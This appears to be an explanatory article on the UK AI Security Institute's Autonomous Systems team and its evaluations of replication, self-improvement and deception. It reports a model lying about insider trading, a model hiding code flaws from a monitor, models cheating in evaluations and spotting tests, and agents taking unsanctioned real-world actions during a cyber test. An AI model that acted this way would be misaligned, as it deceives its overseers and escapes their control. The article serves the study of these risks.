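# Alan Cooney and the Autonomous Systems Team at the UK AI Security Institute

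## Who Alan Cooney is and how the team was set up

Alan Cooney is Head of Autonomous Systems and Control at the UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute tests the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and reports to government on the risks. In 2024 Cooney led its Autonomous Systems team, which assessed how much these models could do without human direction and whether they were gaining abilities that would make them hard to stop.

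Little about Cooney is public beyond short biographies, job titles and documents he co-authored. More is public about the team, mostly in its job adverts, so its early history is easier to reconstruct than his.

### The institute and its subject

The idea for the institute came out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". That November he announced the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The institute followed the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government body that worked on the safety of advanced AI.

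The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the institute's mission in its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The department argued that government had to do some of the testing itself because the companies that made the best models ran most of the evaluations, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests involving national security also required sensitive knowledge that only governments had.

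The department also said that the institute would not regulate, would not declare any system "safe", and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Ministers set up the institute without legislation. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, points out, the institute therefore cannot compel a company to disclose anything, demand changes to a model or block its release. Cooney's team could use its findings to persuade a developer or a minister, but could not force a developer to act on them. The department gave the institute its present name on 14 February 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025).

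In this field, an evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The founding document set out plans for evaluations in four areas: abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. The department named some abilities that might contribute to it, such as deceiving operators, self-copying without help, and adapting when people try to intervene. The department also wanted to track whether AI could speed up the building of more powerful AI.

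Most of these abilities only become a practical concern once a model is an agent, meaning that software connects it to tools such as a command line or a web browser so that it can carry out a task over many steps. For example, an agent that can rent a server and run commands on it might be able to copy itself there, which a model that only answers questions in a chat window cannot do.

People disagreed from the start about whether any of this is a real danger. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state who signed the foreword, conceded that the existence of some of the risks was "contentious and polarising". Geoffrey Irving, who joined the institute as a research director and became its chief scientist, still describes "wide disagreement about the plausibility of the threat" in *Reflections on AISI*. He contrasts loss of control with the misuse of models for biological weapons, where developers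 agree on the details of the threat and have defences in place, so the institute can try to break them. Loss of control had no agreed threat or defences to test in 2024, so the institute hired people to look for the abilities that models would need first.

### From one vacancy to four sub-teams

In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised for a Loss of Control Evaluations Lead, who would "build and lead a team" testing for precursors to extreme harm. The team would begin with uncontrolled self-improvement, as well as autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help and adjusts to whatever it meets there. The institute used the same "build and lead" wording for its posts in cyber misuse and safeguards, which suggests that all three teams were at or near the beginning.

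By spring, the workstream on loss of control had been renamed Autonomous Systems. It was one of five listed in an advert for research scientists that was open until 28 August 2024. The AI Safety Institute described the workstream's job as measuring relevant capabilities in "long-horizon computer-based tasks", which have many dependent steps, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The workstream still covered replication and self-improvement, but these were now to be broken into sub-tasks. Researchers can test whether a model manages each step separately, without waiting for one to replicate itself from end to end.

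The spring advert also widened the subject to include a system's ability to adapt when people try to stop it, and its skill at manipulating people or making profitable deals with them. It covered scenarios that begin with a person misusing a system and scenarios that begin with misalignment, where the system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Measuring capability is relevant to both, since a model able to copy itself could do so on a criminal's orders or without being told to. Such measurements don't show whether a model would copy itself unasked.

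For these posts the institute wanted a doctorate or equivalent research experience, good Python programming skills and some familiarity with large language models. It also asked for knowledge of statistics, such as power calculations, which show how many trials an experiment needs to give a meaningful result. The posts lasted 12 to 24 months and paid between £85,000 and £135,000, about half of which was an allowance on top of the civil-service base salary. Applicants took a coding test, completed a technical exercise at home and had several interviews.

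The AI Safety Institute's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2024), a post of 24 June 2024 devoted to Autonomous Systems alone, gives the fullest account of the team's early design. It describes the mission as "to prevent catastrophic risks from autonomous AI", which is much more ambitious than testing for precursors. Researchers would map the ways an autonomous system could cause a catastrophe, build tools to measure and forecast each risk on frontier models, and try to work out when it would become a material danger. They would then take the results to AI companies and policymakers. The institute's example of such a risk was a system that avoids shutdown by exfiltrating its weights (copying out the numerical parameters that make up the model) and running itself on other hardware.

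The June post divided the team into four.

The agents sub-team's job was to build agents for the other three sub-teams rather than study a threat of its own. The institute wanted these agents to outperform anything publicly available from universities or open-source projects. That is a demanding goal for a government office, but it makes sense because a model that fails a test with poor tools might pass with better ones. The post gave step-by-step reasoning, running Python code and browsing the internet as examples of what an agent system adds to a model.

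The self-improvement sub-team was to study and evaluate the risk that models would become able to improve their own capabilities "continuously and rapidly". Part of the danger is that a safety test measures a model as it was when tested, and a fast-improving system would soon be different.

The first subject in the January advert was auto-replication. Team members working on it would study how an AI system might spread to other hardware or devices, then design and write evaluations for that threat. This was the part of the team most directly concerned with loss of control, because a system is much harder to shut down once copies of it are running on machines its operators do not know about.

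The work on manipulation and deception had the least settled brief. In the spring advert, manipulation was one more skill to measure, useful to a system that needed money or help from strangers. By June, the question in the post was whether people could "effectively detect" an autonomous system deceiving or manipulating its human overseers. A deceptive system would also be a problem for the rest of the team, whose tests rely on a model's performance reflecting its ability.

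In the June post, the institute wanted engineering-leaning candidates who could write production-quality code, typically with at least ten years' experience of doing so, though it would accept four from "a truly exceptional candidate". It also looked for a record of shipping and maintaining complex products, or of scientific excellence. A doctorate, papers at the leading machine-learning conferences or time in a top AI laboratory would help but were not required. Research scientists would be responsible for the rigour of the work and engineers would write most of the research code, but the institute promised small groups in which "everyone does a bit of everything", with wide freedom to choose what to build.

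### Cooney's path to the team

The biography in the OECD's *Alan Cooney*, prepared for a conference in December 2024, describes Cooney as a former investment consultant and start-up founder whose company, Skyhook, was sold in 2023. He also took part in MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with established mentors. He was mentored by Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. By the time of the conference, Cooney was leading the Autonomous Systems workstream and was responsible for assessing the capabilities and risks of frontier systems from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

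The date of Cooney's MATS training is uncertain. MATS's *Alan Cooney*, an alumni biography, places him in the "Autumn 2022" cohort but follows this with a stock paragraph about the summer 2022 programme. MATS's *Dane Sherburn*, about another participant, has the same mismatch, so the template is probably at fault. MATS ran a programme with Nanda among the mentors that began online in November 2022 and continued in Berkeley, California, in January and February 2023, and at the time called it the Winter 2022 cohort. Cooney most likely attended that one. If so, he started training in AI safety before the sale of Skyhook, and his business and research careers overlapped somewhat, although the biographies present them one after the other.

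None of the biographies includes the date when Cooney joined the institute or took charge of the team. He held the title Head of Autonomous Systems by 13 December 2024, when the OECD listed him under it in a conference programme. The January 2024 vacancy was for someone to build a team on replication and self-improvement, the kind of team he was running by that December. The advert doesn't include the appointee's name, so he may have filled that post, succeeded whoever did, or joined in another role and moved up.

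The conference was the OECD's annual meeting on AI and work, and Cooney sat on a panel about agents. The other speakers included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Jesse Dunietz of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Agentic AI*, the OECD's notice for the session, covers systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision, the productivity they might bring, and the risks of lost jobs, mistaken actions and wider harm. The OECD recommended a recording of the session in *More partnerships, more insights, better tools* (2025). The notice has no transcript, and neither it nor any of the biographies quotes Cooney. Readers can only infer his views on the questions his team was set up to answer, if at all, from documents he wrote with others.

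By February 2026 his title had expanded to Head of Autonomous Systems & Control, according to the AI Security Institute's page *Alan Cooney*. Control is the study of how to keep an AI system in check even if it is working against the people in charge of it, for instance by having a second system monitor it. Irving recalls that when the institute took up the subject, no developer had such defences, so researchers had to invent some and then attack them. On 22 November 2026 his MATS mentor page, also titled *Alan Cooney*, still listed the longer title and described his work as empirical research on control and monitoring. Neither page mentions a departure.

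### The merger with the cyber team

Meanwhile the institute had combined its work on autonomy and hacking. In an advert open in February 2026, *Head of Cyber and Autonomous Systems*, it sought a technical lead for both, at £105,000 a year. (Research scientists could earn up to £135,000 under the spring 2024 advert.) The new head would direct several teams within the Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team (CAST), decide which capabilities mattered and how to measure them, and connect the results to the institute's risk models and policy questions so that they would not remain "isolated technical artefacts".

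The advert gives no reason for the merger, but the two subjects had always overlapped. An agent that breaks into a company's network is carrying out a long task without supervision, and an agent that tried to spread to other people's computers would probably need to hack some of them.

By late November 2026 the joint team was evaluating models in cybersecurity, autonomy and AI research and development, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*. AI research and development is close to what the self-improvement sub-team had studied, but most of the description is about cyber work. The team used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and a large set of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. It tested models before release, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos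 Preview, and looked into odd behaviour such as models cheating in evaluations. The description does not mention replication or the manipulation of overseers by name.

Cooney's role after this is unclear. In February 2026 the institute listed him as head of autonomous systems and control while advertising for a head of cyber and autonomous systems. The advert described control as a separate area with its own lead. Perhaps he had moved to control and kept his old title, which would fit the work MATS described in November. The two posts may equally have existed side by side. The institute's adverts do not name who got the job.

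## What the team set out to measure

Three of the team's four sub-teams studied replication, self-improvement and deception. These were already on the list of abilities to look for when the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out its approach to evaluations that February.

The team treated these abilities as warning signs of harm that might follow, though the abilities are not harmful in themselves. A model that copies itself to a rented server has not hurt anyone by doing so, and AI companies want models that can do AI research. People dispute nearly every step of the reasoning that connects these abilities to later harm.

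### Capability, propensity and precursor skills

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats two things as necessary for judging the risk of losing control of AI: a system's capabilities, or what it can do when asked, and its propensities, or what it tends to do unasked. The institute had shown something like an example of each at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

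In one demonstration, the non-profit METR told an agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered as the target. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted an email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. This tested capability, since the agent was following instructions and METR wanted to know how far it would get.

Apollo Research, another testing organisation, put a model in charge of an invented company's share portfolio. The researchers told it that insider trading was illegal, pressured it to make money, and had a "colleague" pass it an insider tip. It traded on the tip 70% of the time, and often lied when its manager asked about the trade. Nobody had told it to lie, so this is closer to evidence of propensity. But the researchers had designed the situation to tempt it, and the institute warned that a single example couldn't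 show how likely such behaviour was in real use.

In 2024 the team mostly measured capability, which is easier to test than propensity, or what a model is inclined to do. Propensity matters much less if a model can't do something even with good tools and a direct request. Showing that a model can do it still leaves open whether it is inclined to. When the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, it had no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves spontaneously, although they had become much better at parts of the task.

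The team also had to distinguish a hazardous capability from the skills that lead up to it. In late 2024, the AI Security Institute offered to pay outsiders for new tests of both dangerous actions and the "foundational skills" that those actions require. Opening an account with a cloud provider is one such skill. Testing for it gives earlier warning but also more false alarms, because ordinary office software might open accounts too. The institute cautioned that even a perfect score on its replication tests would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in reality or would try to.

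### Autonomous replication

The argument that replication could lead to catastrophe needs roughly five premises:

1. An agent can get hold of a model's weights, either its own or another model's.
2. It can get money and computing power without the seller stopping it.
3. It can install a working copy and keep it running when people try to remove it.
4. The copies can multiply faster than people find them and shut them down.
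5. The copies then do serious harm, because a criminal set them going or because they have aims that nobody intended.

The institute's replication tests cover simplified versions of the first three. They provide much less evidence about the fourth and fifth, which depend on how the rest of the world reacts.

The main objection is to the fourth premise. Copies of a large model need specialised chips, and the companies that own most of those chips could refuse to serve them. Governments and cloud providers would also get better at stopping the copies once they knew what to look for. On this view, a system that could barely replicate itself might survive in obscure parts of the internet without becoming powerful. But according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying at scale, since they could earn money by fraud and obtain computing power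 without legal standing.

Replication is worth testing even if the objection is right. A model that can't replicate with plenty of help is unlikely to manage anything harder, like surviving a determined attempt to remove it. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model might still need many other abilities before it was dangerous.

### AI research and self-improvement

The case for watching self-improvement is that agents could speed up AI research, much of which is programming. If agents can do the programming, research should produce better models sooner, and those models can take over more of the research, and so on. If nothing slows this loop, models could improve faster than people can test them or build safeguards for them. METR (2025) points to economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen within months, but adds that researchers disagree about how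 to interpret the measurements so far.

Sceptics mostly argue that bottlenecks could slow the loop. Automating most of a researcher's hours might not speed up a project much if the remaining work is slow or if experiments take a long time to run. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop in July 2025 that some observers expect rapid acceleration and weaker human control, while others see only "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

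The institute paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about the automation of AI R&D. In its cross-post of the study, it said it wanted the researchers' differing predictions and their suggestions for evaluating the relevant capabilities. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, August 2024) reports the results, and the full version, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), describes the method.

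Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each, covering planned topics but leaving room for other questions. Four had worked on large language models at leading companies or on major open-source models. Owen asked how they spent their time and what AI might take over within five years, then showed them two tasks from evaluations under development. One was to replace a given model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to each other, with a more efficient form, then retrain and test the model. The other was to fix an error in code running on graphics chips.

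All eight participants expected engineering to be automated before choosing ideas and interpreting results, but they disagreed about how far this would go. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which might cover half or more of their current work. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

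Their doubts were practical. One pointed out that if an agent reports that a new idea failed, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake. Two thought researchers learn something necessary by writing the code themselves. Three raised the shortage of computing power, which sceptics of the loop also cite as a bottleneck.

Six of the eight thought that agents able to solve tasks like the debugging one would significantly speed up AI research, and five said the same of the attention task. One of the others thought that agents able to solve tasks like the attention one would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Five also suggested measuring how much AI tools help human researchers, rather than only testing agents working alone.

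Eight people, recruited by invitation, are too few to show what the field believes. The two optimists now look closer to the truth, at least on coding. In 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that some of the best engineers he had met were handing nearly all their coding to AI. That supports the premise that agents can do the programming, but it doesn't settle whether the loop would keep accelerating, and Owen said the effect on whole projects was unclear.

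### Deception of human overseers

People control an AI system largely by reading its outputs, testing it, and deciding from the results whether to release it or switch it off. A system that could mislead them without their noticing might stay in use when they would otherwise have stopped it. Deception is therefore dangerous mostly in combination with some other capability that the overseers needed to know about.

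Some early evidence supported the premise that overseers might not notice. In another demonstration at Bletchley Park, Redwood Research had a strong model hide flaws in code and a weaker one look for them. The weaker model missed them around half the time.

Critics usually object that such experiments show what models do in contrived situations. Redwood instructed its model to hide the flaws. Apollo's model was deceptive without being told to be, but language models are trained on many stories about dishonest traders, and it may have been continuing a familiar plot. Neither experiment shows that a model doing routine work has a lasting goal that it tries to hide.

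More tests won't easily settle the matter, because a deceptive model might behave well whenever it recognised a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release. A model can recognise a test without intending to deceive anyone, but its good behaviour in tests is then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

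### Turning a risk into tests

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes the team's method for turning arguments like these into something it could test. The institute published the agenda on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The OECD had listed Cooney as head of the team five months earlier, so he very probably contributed to the part on Autonomous Systems.

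The team began by mapping risks with two techniques from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One of them, fault tree analysis, starts with the event that engineers want to avoid and works backwards through its possible causes. If the event is a car failing to brake for a pedestrian, the causes might be that the sensors miss the pedestrian *or* that the brakes fail. If the car has spare brakes, the main brakes *and* the spare ones must fail. Engineers can then calculate the probability of the event from the probability of each basic fault. Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used a fault tree in this way to assess collision risk and set failure-rate targets for a self-driving car's critical components.

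System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to catch accidents in which every part works as designed, whereas fault trees work best when accidents come from parts breaking. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they ask when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would create a hazard, and what could cause that to happen. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains that the controller can be a person, a team or a program. The same diagram can therefore include a company's managers and its software.

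*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard very close to the team's subject: safeguards too weak for the model they are supposed to contain. Suppose a company approves a model with suitable safeguards, and then another department gives the model more tools. The safeguards are no longer strong enough, even though nobody has made an obvious error and nothing has broken. The paper proposes two rules. Safeguards must always match the model's actual capabilities, and if they fall behind, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model.

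The team combined these maps with what developers told it about their current and planned safeguards. It also sketched safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, to find where those arguments failed. It used the results to list the capabilities that might defeat the safeguards.

It then split each capability into sub-capabilities and arranged them in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each arrow runs from a skill to a larger capability that depends on it. Unlike in a simple tree, a skill can belong to more than one branch, so the ability to make payments can contribute to both renting a server and hiring a person. The team wrote tests for the individual skills, and its replication benchmark had 50 tasks by the time of the agenda.

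Averaging an agent's scores on separate skills can overstate its chance of completing a task that needs all of them. In an invented example, an agent has to book a village hall. Its success rate is 0.9 for finding a hall, 0.9 for checking the date, 0.8 for filling in the form and 0.5 for paying the deposit by card. The average is 0.775, but the agent must do all four, and if the steps are independent its chance of booking the hall is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.324.

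If the agent can also pay by bank transfer, again with a success rate of 0.5, the chance that both methods fail is 0.25. The payment step then succeeds 0.75 of the time and the whole booking 0.486 of the time, even though the agent is no better at any single thing. A test that covered only card payments would understate what it can do.

Independence is a strong assumption. With the same step scores, the original four-step chain could have a success rate as high as 0.5 if the agent tends to succeed or fail at all the steps together, perhaps because it has trouble with some booking websites, or as low as 0.1 if its failures fall on different attempts. The second payment method might also add nothing, if whatever blocks the card blocks the transfer too.

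When steps are tested separately, each test also starts with no earlier mistakes. In a real task, an agent's mistakes can affect later steps, though it may notice them and try again. Step scores can show which skill is holding a model back, but finding out how often it succeeds still requires running the whole task.

### From capability to safeguards and inclination

In a June 2024 hiring post, the AI Safety Institute said it wanted tools to "measure and forecast" the risk from autonomous AI as models improved. By May 2025, the team wanted to find out whether frontier models had "sufficient control mechanisms and alignment for the capabilities they possess". A very capable model might be acceptable if its safeguards were strong enough or if it had no inclination to cause harm, so the team now wanted evidence about safeguards and inclinations as well as capabilities.

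The team planned to study whether models could get around safeguards, meaning the restrictions and oversight that developers apply to them or might apply in future.

To study models' inclinations, the team planned to measure how readily they try to preserve themselves, subvert controls or directly cause catastrophic harm. It also planned to study instrumental behaviour, such as gathering resources because they are useful for almost any goal. The team acknowledged in its agenda that rare behaviour would need new methods. If a model misbehaves once in every thousand runs, a tester who runs it a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while a company running it a million times would see about a thousand cases.

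Two of the 2024 subjects became less prominent in the team's part of the agenda. Persuasion and manipulation of people had their own section, Human Influence, where researchers used a game in which human and AI players tried to deceive each other. Self-improvement was no longer a stated aim of Autonomous Systems, but the institute still measured it. Its December 2025 report included simplified AI research tasks among its tests of autonomy.

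The team had also gone further in planning the change than in making it. In the agenda, the institute described breaking down dangerous capabilities and testing them as its "existing approach", and listed tests of propensity as future research.

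## How the tests were built and agents brought to their best performance

By November 2024 the team had a written standard for new tests. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, set out both requirements and recommendations. Cooney is the fourth of its seven authors, so it is good evidence of methods he endorsed, though not of which ideas were his.

Most of the rules guard against recording that a model can't do something when the test was at fault. A few guard against the opposite error, where a model passes without having the ability.

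### One task under the standard

As an invented example, the treasurer of an allotment society wants to know which members haven't paid this year's subscription. The agent gets a membership list and a bank statement, and must find the non-payers, add up what they owe and email them a reminder.

The designer would have to build this in Inspect, the institute's software for writing and running evaluations. If every designer used different software, one model might outscore another only because the software running it retried failed commands. The institute (AISI) made Inspect public in April 2024. The agent and the scoring code are separate components, so researchers can put a new model or a better agent into an old test. Inspect also logs what the agent did.

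Next, the designer must prove that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one sample of the task. If a page were missing from the bank statement, every model would fail, and the result would look like a limit of AI. The designer must also run the test on a frontier model and check the logs for broken tools or failed connections. One success doesn't prove that every version of the task works, so Black and colleagues require a separate demonstration for each distinct category.

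Scoring must be automatic, because two people marking by hand might disagree about whether "roughly £400" is a correct total, and marking hundreds of attempts is tedious. The authors prefer pass or fail as the main score, since an agent that finds 19 of 20 non-payers still leaves the treasurer with the wrong total. But pass or fail alone would score that agent the same as one that never opened the files, so they also recommend recording other measures, such as the number of payments matched correctly.

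The team allowed an AI model to check an answer against a known one, for example whether "Mrs Patel owes twenty pounds" matches "Patel: £20". It discouraged asking a model to rate a reminder email out of ten, because such ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias. This was stricter than practice elsewhere in the institute. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes models grading open-ended answers against experts' marking schemes, with staff calibrating the grades against human scores.

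An automatic scorer can also pass an agent that cheats, for example by finding the answer file. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reviewers at least have a way to catch it if the logs show every decision, as the standard advises.

Each test should measure one capability. If the treasurer's agent had to return a table with exact column names, it could do the accounts perfectly and still fail because it misspelt a heading. The designer should also split a long task into subtasks and include one run of the whole task. For the treasurer's agent, the subtasks would be reading the statement, matching payments, adding up the debt and sending reminders.

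The authors particularly stress asking an expert how they would do the task. For example, a bookkeeper might use a spreadsheet function to match payments by reference number and finish in five minutes. A task designer who didn't know this might estimate that the task takes an hour and give the agent no spreadsheet.

Other rules keep scores comparable over time. The designer should fix the version of every piece of software and replace live websites with static copies, so that software updates and website redesigns don't change scores. Every test must also include a distinctive string of characters. If a model can reproduce the string, the test has probably leaked into its training data, and its answers may be memorized.

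The treasurer's task would probably fail the recommendation on difficulty, which was to build tests that current models find hard and that would not be "saturated", with scores bunched near the top, for another 12 to 24 months. That is difficult to judge when models improve quickly. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Task length grows eightfold in two years at the slower rate but in about 14 months at the faster one, so a test designed to last two years would be out of date in little more than one. Those figures are for cyber tasks, but they show why the authors liked tests with adjustable difficulty. The treasurer's task could be made harder by adding more members, joint bank accounts and people who pay in instalments.

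Black and colleagues forbid designers to encourage anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world. They suggest simulating a dangerous ability or testing a harmless part of it. In the treasurer example, the agent must not email real people, so a dummy mail server would be enough. The team built simulated websites and networks for its own tests, according to the AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda.

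### The bounty for outside tests

The standard also set the rules for a competition, opened on 5 November 2024, in which AISI offered to pay outsiders for new tests. AISI also wanted to buy or license scaffolds, which are the tools, prompts and error handling that turn a model into an agent.

In the first stage, applicants submitted a design for an evaluation or a proposal for a scaffold, which a member of the technical staff reviewed. Successful applicants then built their evaluation or scaffold, with feedback along the way. Evaluation builders received £2,000 for computing costs at this point. The institute paid in full only if the finished work met its criteria, so a builder could work for weeks and receive nothing beyond the £2,000.

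The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a typical successful task, and more for exceptional work. That is about 30 hours of work at the low end and 75 at the high end, which seems modest for a test that needed expert advice, working simulations and its own software checks.

The institute moved the first deadline from 30 November to 14 December because interest was higher than expected, and set 15 March 2025 as the deadline for finished work. The outcome is unknown. By late October 2026 the institute had not announced the winners, the number of entries or the amount paid on its blog. Accepted tests were to go into a private collection, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean the competition failed.

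### Getting the best out of an agent

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can. A weak scaffold understates a model's ability because the agent can fail for lack of something a real user would easily supply.

In the treasurer's task, a model with no tools has to match 200 payments just by writing text, and will probably make a mistake. If it can run Python, it can write a short program to do the matching. A prompt might tell it to plan first and check the total at the end. If the program fails because of a misspelt file name, a poor scaffold might end the attempt, while a better one returns the error message so that the model can correct itself.

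Fine-tuning goes further by training the model itself on similar tasks. Fine-tuning a closed model requires the developer's permission, which the institute had in some cases but often lacked.

Allowing an agent more attempts at a task can greatly increase its measured success rate, even if nothing else changes. An agent that succeeds on 20% of attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Readers therefore need to know whether a report gives the success rate for a single attempt or for several.

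However, the attempts may not be independent. If a model always solves one in five versions of a task and never solves the others, its success rate stays at 20% even with ten attempts at each. Extra attempts also help little unless someone can tell which one succeeded. A hacker can check immediately whether a password works, but a treasurer with ten conflicting lists of debtors can't easily tell which is right.

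Elicitation can also overstate ability. If researchers adjust a prompt until the agent passes ten tasks and then report its score on those ten, the score partly reflects their adjustments. To avoid this, the institute tuned agents on one set of tasks and tested them on another, as is standard in machine learning.

In 2024 the agents sub-team was responsible for building better agents. By May 2025 the institute also had a Capabilities Post-Training team, which built agents for autonomy and cyber tests. The institute ranked the team's agent first on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, and third among general-purpose agents on a version of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems.

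AISI's Science of Evaluations team wrote a common checklist for elicitation experiments in mid-2025, covering baselines, pilot studies and the reporting of failed ideas. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cited research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

### How much the set-up changes the score

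The AI Security Institute's December 2025 trends report compared the strongest model in a simple scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold built by outside developers. The gap on SWE-bench was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

It isn't clear whether this means a relative increase of 40% or an increase of 40 percentage points. From a starting rate of 40%, the first would take an agent to 56% and the second to 80%. The institute uses "percentage points" for a smaller gain elsewhere in the report, which suggests that this one is relative, but the wording may just be inconsistent. The institute doesn't credit the comparison to a particular team. Its list of contributors to the report includes Jacob Arbeid and Michael Schmatz, who wrote the standard with Cooney, but not Cooney himself.

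The gain was smaller on the institute's own cyber tasks, where better prompts and tools raised a leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved agent needed about 13% as much computing to reach a 25% success rate.

The gap on SWE-bench later narrowed, perhaps because scores were nearing the maximum or because scaffold builders hadn't caught up with new models. Scaffolds still mattered in 2026. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a harder set of software problems. The model scored 50.5% with a scaffold that had only a command line and 54.7% with OpenAI's own coding agent. The smallest version of the model went from 37.4% to 52.1%, so testers who used only the simpler scaffold would have greatly exaggerated the difference between the two models.

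A good scaffold doesn't help if the model won't attempt the task. In October 2025, AISI's Science of Evaluation team published a review of 6,390 transcripts (full logs of agents' attempts) from nine models that each tried 71 hacking exercises ten times. One model failed to engage in about 30% of its attempts. It called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to submit refusals. Other models gave up partway and asked the user for help. Two hardly used their step-by-step reasoning, although the testers had set it to "high".

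In a success rate, all of this would have looked like inability. The team couldn't say how many more tasks the models would have solved without these faults, because it hadn't rerun the tests with them fixed. But the review showed that the standard's log check was too weak, since a designer could satisfy it with a single frontier model. Many of the faults affected one model and not another, so testers need to read the logs for each model they test.

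Those attempts also stopped after 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. In March 2026 the institute and the security company Irregular reported that such limits had begun to make agents look much less capable than they were. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. An average run at the highest limit still cost only about $10, and the expense came from running many tasks several times.

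In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with much larger compute budgets than usual, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. Larger budgets helped a lot on some benchmarks, including hard mathematics, but very little on medical questions. Newer models usually gained more than older ones.

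On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they ran every task both with and without telling the model whether its answers were correct. This feedback helped most on software problems and expert questions. Providing it is generous, since nobody would tell the treasurer's agent that its third list was right. It is more realistic for programming, where an agent can often check its code by running it.

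*More compute, more capability*, a summary by AISI's Science of Evaluation team, reports that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about two hours to about 14 hours. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% faster at the higher limit.

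The Science of Evaluation team, not Cooney's, did all three pieces of research, and much of the evidence came from cyber tests. The findings still affect how to read the autonomy results. In its December 2025 report, the institute acknowledged that it had not used the maximum compute and had not always built custom scaffolds, so it may have underestimated what models could do.

### Simulation and the July 2026 incident

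Testers who want an agent's best performance have a reason to give it more freedom, such as open internet access, but the standard's safety rule is a reason to limit that freedom. An incident in the institute's cyber testing showed how these aims can conflict.

On 28 July 2026, security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Investigators found no real-world harm from the actions. Civil Service World reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the institute disclosed the incident the following week.

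This was a cyber evaluation, and the Autonomous Systems standard covered a different set of tests. The evaluation is still a useful check on the rule that Cooney and his co-authors wrote, though the institute's account does not connect him with it.

The exercise might well have complied with that rule, which covers what a designer encourages an agent to do but not what the agent can reach. The target was a simulated network, and nobody had told the agents to do anything to outsiders. But the testers had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the models' full ability.

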